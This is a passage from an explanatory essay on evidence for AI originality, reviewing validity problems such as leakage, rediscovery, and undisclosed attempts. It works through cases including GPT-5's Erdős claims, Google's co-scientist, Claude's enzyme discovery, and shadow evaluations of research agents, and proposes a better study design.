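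Zhou and Li restored some of the variety in their puzzle models' output by blending the later layers' weights with those from an earlier checkpoint. The blended models found 37 per cent more of the possible solutions with no loss of accuracy on the first attempt.

### Is the sameness an artefact of training?

These studies support the view that much of the sameness in assistants' answers comes from post-training. But calling it an artefact can be misleading, because there is little evidence that developers could remove it without drawbacks. Some of the variety that post-training removes consists of wrong answers, incoherent stories and programs that don't run. The best results so far come from small models, and the Olmo models that kept nearly all their variety were mostly no better than the base model.

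A base model's variety may also be only a copy of human variety. In the book reviews, Llama 2's base model came close to the human mix of praise and criticism. This result is evidence against the diversity version of the claim for that one feature, and only as the claim applies to base models, not assistants. But a model that reproduces every opinion in its training data, in the right proportions, is still repeating what people have already said.

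Variety is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can be right when the consensus is wrong. OpenAI's model had been through post-training before it disproved the unit distance conjecture. Post-training can reduce the number of different answers a model gives while making a correct but unpopular answer more likely.

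## Validity problems that recur across the cases

A proof shows that an answer is correct however the model arrived at it, but most claims about a model's originality don't come with a proof. They depend on how somebody set up a test and what they reported afterwards. Seven problems keep coming up:

- Undisclosed attempts: developers report a success and leave out the failures.
- Leakage: the model had already seen the answer or a close hint of it.
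- Rediscovery: the answer is new to the person announcing it but not to the literature.
- Unacknowledged human input: people supplied an important step, such as the choice of question or of the best output.
- A weak human baseline: the people in the comparison had less time, information or reason to try, or there were no people at all.
- Unreliable judges: the people or models rating the output disagree, share a bias or know whose work they are rating.
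- Overgeneralising: one good output becomes a claim about everything a model writes, or a poor average becomes a claim that no single output can be good.

### Old solutions announced as new

In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found answers to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on 11 others. The list is on Thomas Bloom's website, where, as The Decoder explains, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then described the ten problems as "previously unsolved". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted his post.

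Both posts described the same work, but only the first was true. The site's "open" label was already a poor guide to whether a solution was new. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of the solutions were years old.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, concluded that GPT-5 had simply copied answers from the internet. That means the answers weren't original, but it doesn't make them consensus-shaped. Bloom, who knows these problems better than almost anyone, had missed the papers containing the answers, so GPT-5 had returned something found in very few sources.

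People also disagree about what counts as rediscovery. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii se ceartă pe definiția plagiatului*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, the team behind The AI Scientist rejected the charge from the plagiarism audit of model-written research, arguing that its system had produced different hypotheses and applications even where the methods were similar, and that human authors also forget to cite relevant work. Both points may be fair, but neither makes the methods new. Researchers who test for originality need to decide beforehand how similar an earlier idea has to be to count as rediscovery, and then apply the same standard to human ideas.

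### A hypothesis whose parts were in print

Google's AI co-scientist uses language models to propose and rank scientific hypotheses. Live Science covered its best-known result for general readers in *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

The problem was how the same cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria, get into different bacterial species. Cf-PICIs build their own protein shells but take their tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had found the answer but had not yet published it. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades et al., 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his research, and Google said no.

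Google's answer addresses one kind of leakage, but the team's published work could still have helped the system. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quotes a *New Scientist* report that the system had been given the team's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs take phage tails. Penadés said that everything was already in print, "but in different bits".

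The system still had to go one step further than the 2023 paper. The researchers then believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. A system that only repeated its sources would have repeated that restriction. However, the system may just have overlooked the restriction, and one group's working assumption is not an expert consensus.

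The comparison between ten years and two days is misleading. Penadés's team began this work in 2015 and spent much of the time on experiments, whereas the co-scientist only had to propose a hypothesis. Penadés says in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that his team chose the question because they had already explored it. This meant they could check the co-scientist's answer against a known one, but people who know the answer may ask a better-aimed question. Theirs assumed that cf-PICIs cross between species. It would be fairer to give several microbiologists the same question, the same papers and two days to rank their own hypotheses.

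### An enzyme that another group had studied

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to CNN's reporting, carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in jumbo phages, which have very large genomes. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, calls enzymes with these repeats beside their genes array-associated reverse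 transcriptases.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group hadn't published its findings but had used Claude for much of its work, and Mestre had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. In a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

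Mestre accepts that he cannot prove his material reached the model. He told CNN it was more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part in the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports the stronger suspicion that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and deliberately guided Claude to them.

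The scientists may have steered the agents, since they gave them five example enzymes and did not describe their exact prompts. Another bioengineer told the New York Times that many people in the field knew of Mestre's enzymes. But none of this shows that Anthropic's team knew of them, and five examples from a large family would not necessarily lead the agents to one rare member.

Even if Anthropic's denial is entirely true, Claude could also have learned something relevant without access to anyone's private conversations. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application in 2023 that covered these enzymes among others. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so the text may have been public by 2025. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that described a reverse transcriptase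 in a jumbo phage called MarsHill and a non-coding region beside it. But the 2021 paper apparently didn't include the new part of the claim, that the region contains repeats that work together with the enzyme and a partner gene.

Yoon and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts show Claude finding the family by reading the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. Publishing the full prompts and transcripts would let outsiders check this. A better test would be to insert artificial repeats, which cannot have leaked, next to a few genes in a copy of the database and see whether the agents flag them.

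Mestre found the enzymes first, but that would not weaken the result as evidence about the model if Claude found them unaided, because an expert had independently judged the same pattern worth years of study. The result would still be only modest evidence against the single-output version of the claim, because nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. It would not count against the belief version, because experts had not ruled out such a system.

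### Giving agents a research team's own question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided many of these problems and got a negative result. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when the data in a table have shifted away from what a model expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

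The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses like the authors' own early ones, then dropped the most ambitious within ten hours after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. Neither agent started again from scratch, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. One agent tried a few detection methods without success and concluded that no such method could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

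Kirgis and colleagues disclosed their pilot runs and every intervention. They had patched a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked the agents to write more clearly. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways.

This openness makes the result more informative than an AI-written paper's acceptance through blind peer review, because developers need not mention the rejections. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. If reviewers accept a given weak paper one time in ten, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰).

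Most of the remaining weaknesses in the shadow evaluation work against the agents. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way over several months. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The software bug forced 19 restarts across the two runs, and each time an agent lost some of its accumulated context. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

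The verdict on these two papers is still convincing, because the reviewers mostly objected to poor choices and faulty reasoning that extra days would not have fixed. But it is weak evidence of how often agents fail in general, because with no successes in two attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from zero to 84 per cent.

The evaluation is also weak evidence for the regression-to-the-mean thesis, because the papers did not fail mainly for being conventional. The personas paper got its highest mark, 3 out of 4, for originality. The other paper got 2 for originality, and its reviewer found no original positive contribution. One reviewer noticed that the agent's hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" as it discarded them, which resembles a drift towards safe answers. But Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was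 a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

### Flaws that favour the thesis

Several common designs make models look less original than they are. One compares a model's first answer to a plain prompt with human work that has already been selected for quality. Suppose people and a model have equally good ideas, and that quality follows a bell curve. If each person has ten ideas and publishes the best, while the model gives only one, the human ideas will lead by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. This problem affects both Chen et al. and Zhong et al., which compare model output with published papers. A plain prompt can also make a model seem more repetitive than it is, though better prompts removed only part of the repetition in tests by Schaeffer et al.

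Studies can also treat models and people differently. The plagiarism audit checked only the model's work for faults, and the word-list studies compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from many people.

Overgeneralising can also favour the thesis. If one in 1,000 of a model's outputs is excellent and the rest are ordinary, the average will be ordinary, and a panel that reads 50 outputs will probably see only ordinary ones. But 3,000 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one excellent output, and a reliable checker can find it.

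### The main cases compared

The table covers the four episodes above and five of the main studies. A dash means the problem is minor, doesn't apply, or is not known to have affected the result.

| | Undisclosed attempts | Leakage or rediscovery | Human input | Human baseline | Judges | One output or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Erdős problems | – | Solutions already in print | – | None | Corrected by Bloom | – |
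| AI co-scientist | – | Key parts in print | Experts chose the question | Hypothesis against years of experiments | Knew the answer | One question |
| Claude and the enzymes | – | Disputed | Five examples, exact prompts unpublished | None | No peer review yet | One discovery |
| Shadow evaluations | Pilots disclosed | Unlikely | Three disclosed interventions | Months of specialist work | Not blind | Two papers |
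| Expert-rated research ideas | Selection disclosed | Some apparent copies | – | Many improvised ideas | Low agreement | Mainly averages |
| Range of research ideas | – | – | Prompt favoured synthesis | Published papers | Mostly one model | Whole sets |
| Economics forecasts | – | Screened | – | No human forecasts | Reported results | 21 papers for Astra |
| Expert persuasion trials | – | – | Side assigned | Champions and professionals | Participants' own ratings | Thousands of conversations |
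| Unit distance proof | Number unknown | No known counterexample | – | Decades of specialist work | Mathematicians and Lean | One problem |

The same problem can invalidate one claim without affecting another. For example, the lack of a human baseline doesn't matter for the unit distance proof, but it invalidates any test of the diversity version of the claim, because that version compares models with people.

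### A study that would avoid most of these problems

Researchers could start by collecting questions with known but unpublished answers, as in the shadow evaluations. Contributors would keep their results out of commercial chatbots to prevent a dispute like the one over the enzymes. Where possible, each question would have a checkable answer, such as a measurement, the direction of an effect or a formal proof. A few questions could use artificial data, like the planted DNA repeats, to catch models that rely on something they have already seen.

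Before anyone outside the contributing teams learned the answers, a panel of specialists would record its own answers and its confidence in them. The organisers would also publish the number of questions, the prompts, the budget and the rule for choosing a final answer. Epoch AI already fixes the problems and the budget in advance in its test on open Erdős problems. The organisers would then release every run, including the failures.

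A separate group of specialists would get the same questions, background material, time and number of attempts as the models. The same rule would select the best answer from each group. The models would answer with both a plain prompt and the prompt that did best on practice questions. If the better prompt closed most of the gap with the specialists, the usual way of prompting would be the main problem.

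To test the belief version, the organisers would look at the questions where a model disagreed with the panel. Suppose the panel answers 200 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 per cent right, and a model disagrees with it on 30. If the model had picked those 30 at random, it would be right on about six. If it is right on 15, luck is a poor explanation, because random picks would do that well less than once in 1,000 such tests.

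The calculation has to include the panel's confidence, because a model could do well just by disagreeing where the experts were nearly split. If well-calibrated experts were only 55 per cent confident on those 30 questions, a model that disagreed every time would be right on 13 or 14 without knowing anything the experts didn't. The test therefore needs plenty of questions on which the experts are confident.

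Some questions would still need human judges, especially those that ask for a research idea. An editor would put all the ideas in the same style and hide whether each came from a person or a model. A second team, also unaware of the source, would search the literature for earlier versions of every idea. Judges would rate novelty before seeing any results, because a disappointing experiment could lower the novelty score, as may have happened in Si and colleagues' second study.

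The number of judges matters too. If the scores of two judges correlate at *r*, the average of *k* judges has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.2, three judges give a reliability of only 0.43, too low to identify the most original idea, while ten give 0.71.

Finally, the organisers would report how often a single answer in each group was both unusual and good, and how much the group's answers differed from one another. They would compare the variation in repeated answers from one model with the variation in repeated answers from one person and, separately, in single answers from many people.

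Money and expert time limit the size of such a study. Epoch AI allows $300 per problem, so running one model on 68 problems costs up to about $20,000. Experts need days to review each paper of open-ended work, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. In medicine and economics, where a result may take years, researchers could seal the models' and the panel's answers now and open them when the trials finish.
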